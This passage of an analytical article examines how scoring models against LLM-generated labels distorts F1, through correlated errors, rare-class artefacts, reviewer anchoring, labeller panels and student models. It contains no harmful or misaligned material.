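In the other three languages, XLM-R still led when scored against the silver labels, but its lead fell from 0.218 to 0.062 in Spanish, from 0.187 to 0.080 in Italian and from 0.091 to 0.071 in French. Averaged over all four languages, the lead fell from 0.18 to 0.05. A team that saw a difference of 0.05 might reasonably choose a model on price or convenience and lose far more quality than it realised.

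Suppose the company launches a model in any language where its F1 reaches 0.6, an invented threshold. On gold labels, XLM-R passes in English, Spanish and French but fails in Italian. On silver labels, it passes only in French. Curie passes only in French on gold labels and in no language on silver labels. The silver labels cause only wrong rejections, so the company would hold back working products and buy annotation it did not need, but it would not release a bad model. Even a flawless extractor would fail in all four languages on silver labels, though it would narrowly miss the threshold in French with an F1 of 0.596.

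Even at a lower threshold of 0.4, the method would have given a wrong result in English. Curie and XLM-R both pass on gold labels, but only Curie passes on silver labels.

Every error has the same sign, so adding the average error of 0.16 to every silver score reduces the mean absolute error from 0.16 to 0.08. The team would need gold labels to calculate that average. The errors range from 0.07 to 0.31, so a single constant cannot correct them all. After the correction, XLM-R gets 0.55 in English, still below the threshold of 0.6 and still behind Curie at 0.57.

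XLM-R's silver scores would also have led a company to spend its annotation budget on the wrong language. On gold labels, XLM-R scores lowest in Italian (0.571) and considerably higher in Spanish (0.659), but on silver labels Spanish is lowest, just below Italian. The silver scores rank the four languages in the same order as GPT-4's own gold F1: French, English, Italian, Spanish. A company that paid for more Spanish training labels on this evidence would have been responding to GPT-4's weakness in Spanish. Curie's silver scores rank the languages correctly, although Spanish and Italian are almost equal.

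### The conclusion the researchers drew, and its limits

Du and colleagues judged the XLM-R errors too large for a practitioner to decide confidently whether a language needs more human labels or a model is ready to launch. They recommended against using an LLM with a few-shot prompt to measure performance on complex language tasks, and preferred to estimate F1 from how much separately trained copies of a model disagree.

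The results support that advice for GPT-4 as prompted in this experiment. The wider claim about complex tasks rests on one task, one labeller and four European languages. The data is private, so outsiders cannot inspect the labels or repeat the scoring. The paper also doesn't specify which of OpenAI's several GPT-4 versions was used.

It also leaves out the rule for matching phrases. If the researchers required exact matches, some of the error could come from disagreements about where a phrase starts and ends, like "support" against "support team" in the earlier example. In that case, GPT-4's labels captured the content of the survey answers better than its F1 suggests, but the silver scores would be just as useless for a decision based on exact-match F1.

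Du and colleagues also don't report how well two human annotators agreed. One survey answer may have several reasonable lists of keyphrases. *An Analysis of Datasets, Metrics and Models in Keyphrase Generation* criticises the usual practice of matching against a single reference list, which is likely to be incomplete, and points out that the right keyphrases depend on what they are for. Some phrases counted as GPT-4's mistakes may therefore be acceptable ones that the annotators left out. XLM-R and Curie could learn the labelling team's preferences from thousands of examples, while GPT-4 had 100.

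*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) measured how much the choice of human labels can change a score, using customer-service texts in six languages annotated for personal information. It scored the same answers against the official human labels and then against an expert's independent annotation. With the expert's labels, strict F1 was 0.050 lower for one set of answers and 0.020 lower for another, and 0.076 lower in the worst language. Both sets of answers came from human annotators, and the official labels were partly copied from one of them, which inflated that set's score. XLM-R's errors in English and Spanish are about four times the largest of these shifts, but Curie's are similar in size to the shifts. People may well disagree more about keyphrases than about personal information, so the comparison is only rough.

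The experiment may also differ from a real launch in a new language. Du and colleagues describe fine-tuning XLM-R on all ten languages, but introduce their results as tests on languages held out of the fine-tuning. If the first description applies to the silver-label test, the models had already learned from human labels in every language tested. A model without that training might have a lower gold F1, and its silver score might then be off by a different amount. It is also unclear whether the 100 prompt examples came from the training data or the test data. Any overlap with the test data would have made GPT-4's labels look more accurate than they were.

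The paper contains several slips. It gives the average silver-label error as 15.7%, but both its table and the scores of the individual training runs yield 16.0%. In places it calls the GPT-4 set-up "zero-shot", although the prompts held 100 examples. An appendix table prints GPT-4's gold F1 under the wrong heading. The headings have evidently shifted by one column, because in English the last column, labelled as a predicted score, holds the difference between the other two. The test sets listed by language add up to 14,210 items, but the text gives 19,210. None of these slips changes the eight rows above.

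### Newer labellers

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the experiment with a newer labeller, and only Qualtrics has the data to repeat it exactly. The closest later test is in Chaganti's *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026). Three LLMs marked names of people, organisations, products and so on in 93 long articles, and a name became a silver label if at least two of the LLMs marked it. People then corrected these labels to produce the gold set. Chaganti scored nine systems against both the silver and gold labels.

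The average error was 0.024, less than a sixth of the error in the keyphrase experiment. The silver scores were up to 0.037 too low for encoders, which label spans of an existing text, as XLM-R does, and up to 0.029 too high for models that generate their answer as new text. These small errors reversed a close comparison. The encoder GLiNER-large trailed DeepSeek-R1-8B, a text generator, by 0.582 to 0.608 on silver labels but led by 0.619 to 0.578 on human labels.

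The comparison with 2023 makes the newer labellers look better than they are, because names are easier to define than keyphrases and the people who made the gold set started from the LLMs' labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shows that such suggestions can strongly influence annotators. Crowd workers assigned themes to 200 quotations about COVID vaccination, some with suggestions from GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels made without its suggestions and 0.79 against labels made with them.

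Chaganti acknowledges this bias and tested the panel of LLMs on two public datasets that already had human labels. The panel's F1 was 0.95 on the corrected articles, but 0.83 on news sentences and 0.75 on noisy text written by internet users. A perfect system scored against the panel's labels on that noisy text would therefore get an F1 of 0.75 instead of 1.

Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, fine-tuned a larger version of XLM-R to find personal information, using both LLM and human labels. The model's F1 for exact boundaries was 0.878 on human-labelled text in seven languages and 0.802 on text in 35 languages that GPT-6-Luna had mostly labelled. The texts and languages differ, so the gap of 0.076 does not measure estimation error.

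In the same paper, adding human-labelled data to the LLM-labelled training data raised F1 by ten points on the human-labelled tests but left it essentially unchanged on the LLM-labelled ones. A team with only LLM-labelled tests would have concluded that the human data was a waste of money. Some of the gain may come from the model learning the human annotators' labelling conventions, which Graehl found differ from those of LLMs.

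Silver scores can also be much too high. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Llama's labels had an average F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against unaided crowd workers' labels. GPT-4 also produced the silver labels in the keyphrase experiment, where they led to underestimates, so its labels do not always bias scores in the same direction.

Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, found a gap in the same direction with a newer labeller. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to find optional and standard features in car adverts. To make the training labels, people marked the phrases and Google's Gemini matched them to a catalogue. The model's F1 was 0.684 on other adverts labelled this way and 0.552 on adverts labelled entirely by people. The two sets contain different adverts, so the labels may not account for the whole gap of 0.13, but differences in how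 rare the features were explain only about 0.01 of it. In an audit of 60 disagreements between the model and the human labels, about a third arose because the annotators had missed features or matched them wrongly.

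## Why the error looks small when the model is weak

Curie's silver scores were off by only 0.094 on average, compared with 0.225 for XLM-R. Du and colleagues worried that this was an artefact of "both models having a low F1 score", apparently meaning Curie and GPT-4, but they didn't test the idea. A reanalysis of their published scores suggests they were largely right. None of the reanalysis's calculations come from their paper.

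### Less room for error

A silver F1 cannot fall below zero, so it cannot underestimate a model by more than the model's gold F1. Curie's gold F1 in Italian was 0.384, so its silver F1 could be at most 0.384 too low, however bad the labels were. For XLM-R in French, the limit was 0.765. Dividing each error by the gold F1 adjusts for this difference.

| Language | XLM-R error | Share of gold F1 | Curie error | Share of gold F1 |
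|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.313 | 44% | 0.070 | 15% |
| Spanish | 0.291 | 44% | 0.135 | 31% |
| French | 0.104 | 14% | 0.084 | 12% |
| Italian | 0.193 | 34% | 0.086 | 22% |
| Average | 0.225 | 34% | 0.094 | 20% |

XLM-R's average error is 2.4 times Curie's in absolute terms but only 1.7 times as a share of gold F1, and in French the two models are almost level. Curie's Spanish score is nearly a third below its gold F1, an error few teams would accept.

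The limit applies only to underestimates. An overestimate can be as large as one minus the gold F1, so a weak model can be overrated by more than a strong one. Curie's low F1 kept its errors small because every silver score in the experiment was too low.

### What the product rule predicts

Under the product rule, silver F1 is roughly G × L, the model's gold F1 times the labeller's. The error is then

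G − G × L = G × (1 − L),

so a given labeller takes the same percentage off every model's score. GPT-4's gold F1 in English was 0.427, which means that every model should lose 57%. That would be 0.40 for XLM-R and 0.28 for Curie, with no difference in the quality of the labels.

Averaged over the four languages, the rule predicts errors of 0.38 for XLM-R and 0.27 for Curie. The actual errors were smaller, at 0.22 and 0.09. The gap between the models was 0.13, close to the predicted 0.11, so Curie's lower F1 accounts for most of its apparent advantage. The exception is English, where Curie's error was 0.24 smaller than XLM-R's and the rule accounts for only about half of the difference.

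All eight silver scores were higher than the rule predicts, by between 0.09 (XLM-R in English) and 0.21 (Curie in English and XLM-R in French). The rule leaves out wrong phrases that GPT-4 and the model both pick by chance, but these are unlikely to explain the excess. Under the fuller formula, they could explain it only if between 29% and 68% of all candidate phrases were true keyphrases, and a survey answer contains far too many possible phrases for that. Shared mistakes are a more likely cause, as are items that are easy for both, such as one-word answers that leave little to get wrong. We cannot separate these two causes using the published scores.

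So Curie's error is 0.094 because 0.18 of extra agreement offsets most of the predicted loss of 0.27. The two may not offset each other as well on another task.

### A model about as good as its labeller

The silver scores all ended up near GPT-4's gold F1, so the estimation error is roughly the gap between the model's gold F1 and GPT-4's. Curie's gold F1 was on average 0.07 above GPT-4's, and XLM-R's was 0.25 above it. Ignoring Curie's output and using GPT-4's gold F1 as the estimate would have given an error of 0.070, smaller than the 0.094 from scoring Curie against GPT-4's labels.

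The French results suggest that low F1 alone does not explain the small errors. Both models had their highest gold F1 in French, so on that explanation their errors should have been largest there. Instead, XLM-R had its smallest error in French and Curie its second smallest. GPT-4 also performed best in French, which brought it closer to XLM-R than in any other language. Across the eight cases, the error correlates at 0.93 with the model's distance from GPT-4 and at only 0.42 with the model's gold F1. Part of the higher correlation is built in, because the error and the distance are both differences from the same gold F1, and eight cases are few.

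Both fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 in every language, so the experiment didn't test a model that was clearly worse than its labeller. If such a model's silver score also stayed near the labeller's F1, the score would be too high.

These comparisons use GPT-4's gold F1 from the paper's main results. If the headings in the faulty appendix table were correct, the silver scores would differ from GPT-4's F1 by 0.12 instead of 0.03. The headings are probably wrong, because the Spanish and Italian rows show the same shifted columns as the English ones, apart from rounding and one likely misprint. The French rows match neither the printed headings nor the shifted columns.

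### Rare classes: high accuracy, low F1

The artefact is worse for rare categories, where a low F1 is common and accuracy hides it. A model that marks every item as positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence p, so its F1 is

2p / (1 + p).

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information about individual items maximises its expected F1 by marking every item positive. Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, propose this score as a minimum for any new model. On eight public datasets with 12% to 46% positives, the minimum ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. On the heart disease dataset, which had the highest minimum, two of five standard algorithms failed to reach it. *MoVa* (2025), on classifying moral values in text, uses a lower minimum, the score of a guesser that marks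 the right share of items positive at random. Its F1 equals p, the share of positives.

| Prevalence | F1 from marking everything | F1 from marking the right share at random | Accuracy from marking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 99% |

Suppose 5% of messages are complaints, and a labeller marks 5% of messages at random. A model that marks every message gets an F1 of 0.095 on both the gold and silver labels, and a model that marks none gets zero on both, so the estimation error is zero for each. A perfect model gets an F1 of 1 on the gold labels but about 0.05 on the silver ones, an error of 0.95. A team that tested the silver labels only on the two useless models would wrongly conclude that the labels were accurate.

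Real labels can come close to this. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, had GPT-4 label 14 yes-or-no tasks from five social science studies, each with 1,000 human-labelled test items. GPT-4's median accuracy was 0.88, but its median F1 was only 0.59. The table shows four tasks where the two measures differ widely. The paper doesn't give the number of positives in each test set, so the table's counts are inferred from the published scores.

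| Task | Positives per 1,000 | GPT-4 accuracy | Accuracy of the best constant answer | GPT-4 F1 | F1 from marking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a religious group | 17 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Mentions a racial or ethnic group | 26 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "CV", from a study of fear and hate speech | 4 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Manifesto sentence about the future | about 610 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

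In the three tasks where positive cases are rare, GPT-4 was no more accurate than labeling every case negative. The manifesto task had the lowest accuracy of the four but the highest F1, at 0.85. That score is less impressive because labeling every sentence positive would give an F1 of 0.76.

These results are old, but the arithmetic applies to any labeller. A model's gold and silver accuracy can differ only because of items where the human and machine labels disagree. In the religion task, the labels disagreed on about 2% of items, so no model's accuracy could have been off by more than about 0.02, but a perfect model's F1 would have been off by 0.39. A team that checked its silver labels by comparing accuracies would have found almost no error, however wrong its F1 scores were.

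Pangakis and Wolken also fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on human labels for the same task. With 250 training examples, it found only 2 of the 17 positives and raised no false alarms, for a gold F1 of 0.21. With 1,000 examples, it found 12 and raised 4 false alarms, for a gold F1 of 0.73. They didn't score these models against GPT-4's labels, but if the models' errors were independent of GPT-4's, the silver F1 would be 0.10 for the weak model and 0.44 for the strong one. GPT-4's labels would then understate F1 by 0.11 for the weak model and 0.28 for the strong one. The weak model's error would be much smaller in absolute terms but larger as a share of its gold F1, at half compared with about two fifths for the strong model.

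In the "CV" task, GPT-4 marked about 28 posts as positive, but only one of them was among the four real positives. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) limit such errors by tuning their prompts to minimise false positives while requiring a minimum recall (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

### A recent example in Bengali

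*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) used four LLMs to label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. The LLMs had instructions to answer "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when unsure. The researchers then scored models trained on machine labels against both Claude's labels and human labels for 500 comments.

For hate and sarcasm, every model had a macro-F1 of 0.48 or 0.49 on both sets of labels. The estimation error was therefore at most 0.01. But a model that never says yes would also score 0.48 or 0.49, because macro-F1 averages a near-perfect score on "no" with a zero on "yes". Accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.97, which makes the models look competent. (Some of these accuracies don't fit the class counts in the paper, so the match with a constant "no" may not be exact.)

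On the topic task, RemBERT, a multilingual model, had a macro-F1 of 0.09 on both Claude's labels and human ones, so the error was zero to two decimals. Its accuracy was 0.39 on Claude's labels and 0.58 on human ones. A model that answered "Other" every time would get the same human-label scores. Macro-F1 was so close to its floor that it barely reflected a large difference between the two sets of labels, while accuracy was off by 0.19. RemBERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.73 in the paper's main benchmark, which used LLM labels, and the paper doesn't explain why the score was so much lower here.

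Newer labellers can have a low F1 too. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to sort news reports about political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. Its F1 for the "Other" category was 0.404 on their development sample, so a perfect model would have scored 0.404 for that category against Llama's labels. They warn that a low F1 can come from unclear written instructions or inconsistent human labels as well as from a weak model. For each major kind of error, they read five to ten documents and checked whether the written rules supported the human label, the model's label or neither. On documents held back for testing, clarifying the rules reduced the errors they had diagnosed. For one of their two sets of rules, the original trained coders had reached an agreement score of 0.78 (1 would be perfect), but independent coders with only the written version reached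 about 0.43. An LLM given only the written rules may also lack the trained coders' unwritten conventions.

### Checks that expose the artefact

The simplest check is to report the error both as an absolute figure and as a share of gold F1. For common categories, the team should also compare the error with the model's lead over a trivial baseline. In the manifesto task, an error of 0.05 would be only 6% of an F1 of 0.85, but more than half of the model's 0.09 lead over a baseline that marks everything.

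A team can run part of the baseline check without human labels. If the labeller marks a share q of the items, a model that marks everything gets a silver F1 of 2q / (1 + q). In the Italian example, the labeller marked 20% of messages, so the baseline is 0.33, and the classifier's silver F1 of 0.79 is well above it. When a model barely beats the baseline, a small estimation error is no evidence that the labels are good. With some gold labels, the team can also shuffle the labeller's answers randomly across the messages and recalculate the error. If the error stays as small, the silver labels were no more useful for scoring that model than random ones.

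The comparison also needs a strong model, preferably one better than the labeller. If Du and colleagues had tested only Curie, they might have recommended the method. A team without a strong model can treat the human labels as the output of a perfect model. Their gold F1 is 1 and their silver F1 equals the labeller's gold F1, so in the keyphrase experiment the errors would have been 0.57 in English, 0.68 in Spanish, 0.40 in French and 0.64 in Italian.

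A check of GPT-4's labels that uses a weak early version of a model can become outdated as the model improves. If a team had validated the labels on Curie and then switched to XLM-R, the average error would have more than doubled, even with the same labels.

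## Shared errors: when machine labels make a model look too good

Every silver score in the keyphrase experiment was too low. Silver scores can also be too high if the labeller and the evaluated model make the same mistakes. If both mark a harmless message as a billing complaint, the model's false alarm counts as a correct answer. A complaint that both miss is left out of the answer key, so missing it doesn't lower the model's score.

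A few shared mistakes are not enough, because the labeller's other mistakes still cost the model points. Suppose the labeller and the model each mark the right number of messages, and count misses and false alarms together as mistakes. Then

silver F1 − gold F1 = (shared mistakes − half of the labeller's mistakes) / number of real positives.

So silver F1 is too high exactly when the model repeats more than half of the labeller's mistakes. The earlier labeller with a gold F1 of 0.70 missed 60 of 200 complaints and wrongly flagged 60 non-complaints. If a weak classifier with a gold F1 of 0.50 repeats 90 of those 120 mistakes, its silver F1 is 0.65. The strong classifier makes only 40 mistakes in total, fewer than half of the labeller's 120, so its silver F1 must be below its true 0.90.

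### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the three wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

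Nearly every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Two HELM models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the official answers, since two models that both answer correctly would then appear to share a mistake.

Using a labeller from a different company removes only a small part of the overlap. After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also share a larger proportion of their mistakes. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than company, and an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5 points.

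Kim and colleagues then took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the key for scoring the other models. The scores tended to be too high for models weaker than the one that supplied the key and too low for stronger ones. Models from the same company as the one that supplied the key sometimes gained a lot.

The 60% figure helps explain this pattern. On 100 questions that the key gets wrong, a weak model that answers 30 correctly loses 30 points it should have received. It also matches the key on 60% of the other 70, which gives it 42 points it shouldn't have, so its score is too high. A strong model that answers 60 correctly loses 60 points and gains only 24, so its score is too low. If wrong answers matched the key only a third of the time, the weak model would gain about 23 points, and its score would be too low as well.

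All of these models are general-purpose LLMs, but teams often want to score a classifier. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLMs with two classifier-like models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities instead of text. All of them graded essays, dialogues and answers that people had already graded. The researchers took the 84 errors that each classifier was most confident about and checked three LLMs on the same items. The LLMs gave the same wrong grade as Jev 96% of the time and the same wrong grade as the Decider 87% of the time. If the errors had been unrelated, the grades would have matched about half the time.

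These two figures probably overstate the overlap a typical team would find. On most of Jev's confident errors, the human graders disagreed with each other, so some of Jev's grades may be reasonable. The Decider has 27 billion parameters, far more than a typical specialist, and part of its training data came from a model closely related to one of the three LLMs. Still, a model that works differently from an LLM can make many of the same mistakes.

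### Why the keyphrase models still scored too low

XLM-R repeated some of GPT-4's mistakes in at least three of the four languages, yet GPT-4's labels understated XLM-R's F1 in all four. This fits the pattern Kim and colleagues found, because both fine-tuned models were better at the task than GPT-4.

Assuming every list of keyphrases had the right length, XLM-R made about half as many mistakes as GPT-4 in English and Spanish. By the rule about half of the labeller's mistakes, XLM-R's silver F1 in those languages could have been too high only if GPT-4 had also made at least 97% of XLM-R's mistakes. The figure is 86% in French and 75% in Italian. For Curie, which was only slightly better than GPT-4, it is between 52% and 62%.

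A specialist that clearly beats its labeller is therefore fairly safe from this kind of error. With a newer labeller, the specialist is more likely to be the weaker of the two, and its score is more likely to be too high. But a better labeller makes fewer mistakes for the specialist to share. Under the same assumptions, silver F1 can exceed gold F1 by at most one minus the labeller's gold F1, so labels from a model with a gold F1 of 0.95 can overstate the specialist's F1 by at most 0.05.

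### When people review the labeller's suggestions

A labeller's mistakes can also end up in labels that a team regards as gold, because annotators often save time by starting from an LLM's suggestions and correcting them.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the experiment described earlier, 410 crowd workers chose from 20 themes to label quotations about COVID vaccination. Five people read each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions got them as a plain list, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as choices already highlighted on the form.

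The plain list alone raised GPT-4's average F1 by 0.32. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the whole increase came from the change in the answer key. In a repeat with Llama 3.1 70B, the increase was 0.35. For the theme of health education, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show, as the number of quotations labeled as being about basing decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. The workers with suggestions were not faster.

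The experiment had no expert labels, and unaided workers often disagreed with each other, so some of the suggestions may have improved the key. But a team that saw only the higher F1 could not have told whether the key had improved or had just moved closer to GPT-4's labels.

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) measured how such a key affects other models as well. The benchmark tests how well a model can extract 30 standard facts, such as the licence or the annotation method, from papers that present datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the answers for 102 papers. At least three people checked each answer, and the reviewers replaced 12% of them. For 10 of the papers, the researchers repeated the whole process starting from GPT-5.4's answers, which produced a second set of 290 gold answers.

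| Model | Score on gold that began as Sonnet 4.5's answers | Score on gold that began as GPT-5.4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.695 | 0.681 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.708 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.608 | 0.678 |

The scores combine exact matching with grades from an LLM judge, so they are not F1 scores, and ten papers is a small sample. But the effect on the two models that supplied the starting answers is much too large to be chance. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's score on the gold labels that started from its own answers is 0.886 to 0.965.

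Other models were much less affected. The scores of the ten others that read each paper in a single pass changed by about 0.03 on average, though Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Mini changed by more than twice that, each scoring higher on the gold labels based on its own family. GPT-5.4 itself lost most of its advantage when it worked in several steps. In one such set-up, where it used tools, its score fell from 0.607 on the Sonnet-based gold to 0.548 on the GPT-based gold. In three other multi-step set-ups, its score rose by 0.04 to 0.07.

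So a reviewed key mainly favours the exact output that the reviewers approved. Many of the facts are free text with several acceptable answers, and a reviewer who sees one of them has little reason to change it. If the model a team is evaluating has no connection to the labeller, a reviewed key is a smaller problem than GPT-5.4's jump suggests. But a model that imitates the labeller could gain much of the labeller's advantage.

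### Whether a panel of labellers helps

Several of the newer datasets use a vote among LLMs instead of a single labeller. A vote removes a mistake only if most of the models label the item correctly, so voting helps less when the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as gold. The average correlation ρ between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent voters that would carry the same information:

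effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the number of effective votes above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Using models from different companies hardly helped. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with one model per family had only 1.9 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

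The panel's majority label was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a team needs gold labels to know which model is best. The nine models averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, so a team that picked one at random would, on average, have done worse than the panel.

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels were wrong. A team that sends only disputed items to human annotators would miss these errors. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree on, so the error rate would probably be lower on clearer tasks. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes.

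In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found somewhat more independence among weaker models. Their judges chose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Three of the strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and together they were worth 1.4 votes.

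| Panel, on the same 400 pairs | Judges | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 2.8 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.933 |
| Six frontier and five small models | 11 | 3.8 | 0.915 |

The mixed panel had the highest number of effective votes but was less accurate than the three strong models. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 0.713 compared with 0.680. The number of effective votes therefore doesn't predict accuracy, as Hossain and colleagues point out. It measures how much the votes narrow the uncertainty. A team with ten votes on each of 100 messages has a sample of 100 messages. When the researchers instead treated each vote as a separate observation, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that vanished once they counted each item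 only once.

In the same study, the errors of frontier and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, so a frontier labeller may share few mistakes with a small specialist model that learned from human labels. This advantage may disappear if the small model learned from the labeller.

### A model trained and scored on the same labeller's output

Many teams use the same LLM to label both their training data and their test set. A model trained on another model's output, called a student, learns the labeller's consistent mistakes along with its correct answers, and the test counts both as correct.

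Suppose a labeller has a gold F1 of 0.70 and makes 120 mistakes. A student model trained on its labels repeats 96 of those mistakes and adds 20 misses and 20 false alarms of its own. The student's gold F1 is 0.66, but its silver F1 is 0.84. A company that requires a silver F1 of 0.80 would launch the student and reject a perfect classifier, whose silver F1 would be only 0.70.

Students can copy their teachers this closely. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter student that learned to label chess games from a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. On test games, the student matched the teacher's labels slightly better than a second run of the teacher did, because the teacher's output varies randomly from run to run while the student always gives the most likely answer. Contradictions appeared in 4.5% of the student's labels and 4.7% of the teacher's. A "clean" version of the student reduced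 this to 0.5%, but scoring it against the teacher's labels would have penalised it for each of the teacher's mistakes it avoided.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting bias when LLMs grade free text. The researchers trained student models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the same three LLMs choose the better of two students' answers. A bias score of 20% means, for example, that a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other student's teacher is.

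| Teachers compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in two of the three pairings and almost absent in the third, so a student doesn't always score higher when its teacher is the judge. The smallest students benefited most, perhaps because they mainly learn surface features such as format. These percentages do not carry over to F1, because a labeller produces the reference labels without seeing the student's wording.

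High scores for student models can also mislead researchers about the quality of the labels. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) used GPT-4 to relabel 2,530 messages to therapists for ten kinds of distorted thinking, such as assuming the worst. They kept the labels that GPT-4 gave in at least four of five runs. A small model trained and tested on these labels had an F1 of about 0.6, compared with 0.31 for one trained and tested on the original human labels. The researchers took this as support for GPT-4's labels, but a labeller that makes the same mistakes every time is also easy to imitate. Three psychology experts compared the GPT-4 and human labels on 101 messages where the two differed, and their preferences split almost evenly. The human labels were a poor standard too, since the original annotators had agreed on only about a third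 of the messages.

Some teams check the labeller with a second LLM. *Maya a1* (2026) tested its classifier on labels that LLMs from the Qwen family had written and filtered. A Gemma model labelled the 607 test items independently and agreed with 94% to 99% of Qwen's labels. This agreement makes it unlikely that many labels reflect quirks of Qwen alone, but the check cannot reveal mistakes that Qwen and Gemma share.

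The direct way to measure the inflation is to score one student against both its teacher's labels and human labels for the same texts. *MultiSoc-4D* did this in Bengali, but its models scored so close to what always giving the same answer would score that we can learn little from them about a useful student. *Auto-Features* found an apparent inflation of 0.13, but the two scores came from different adverts.

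*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) gives a rough upper limit on how much shared errors can inflate accuracy. Its classifiers predict whether an LLM will answer a maths problem correctly. GPT-4o mini labelled the training data, but people labelled the test set for one of the two LLMs. They agreed with GPT-4o mini on 91% to 95% of the items, depending on the dataset. A classifier that copied GPT-4o mini perfectly would therefore score 100% against GPT-4o mini's labels but only 91% to 95% against the human labels.

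## Ranking studies: whether machine labels at least pick the better model

A team choosing between two models can use inaccurate scores as long as the better model still scores higher. This is the best argument for silver labels, and it has some mathematical support.

Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, studied noisy yes-or-no labels mainly as training data, but the result applies to testing too. Suppose a labeller gives the right answer with probability γ on every item, so that its mistakes fall at random. The expected difference in accuracy between any two models is then

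silver lead = (2γ − 1) × gold lead.

If the labeller is right 90% of the time, a lead of 10 points shrinks to 8. The better model still ranks first as long as the labeller is right more than half the time. Haddad proved similar results for some measures of ranking quality, but not for F1. The order is also not guaranteed if the labeller's error rate can vary freely between search queries, because the mistakes may then favour the worse model. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives conditions under which one such measure still ranks models in the right order even when errors depend on the item, and an example in which dropping one condition breaks the guarantee.

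### Simulated hate speech classifiers

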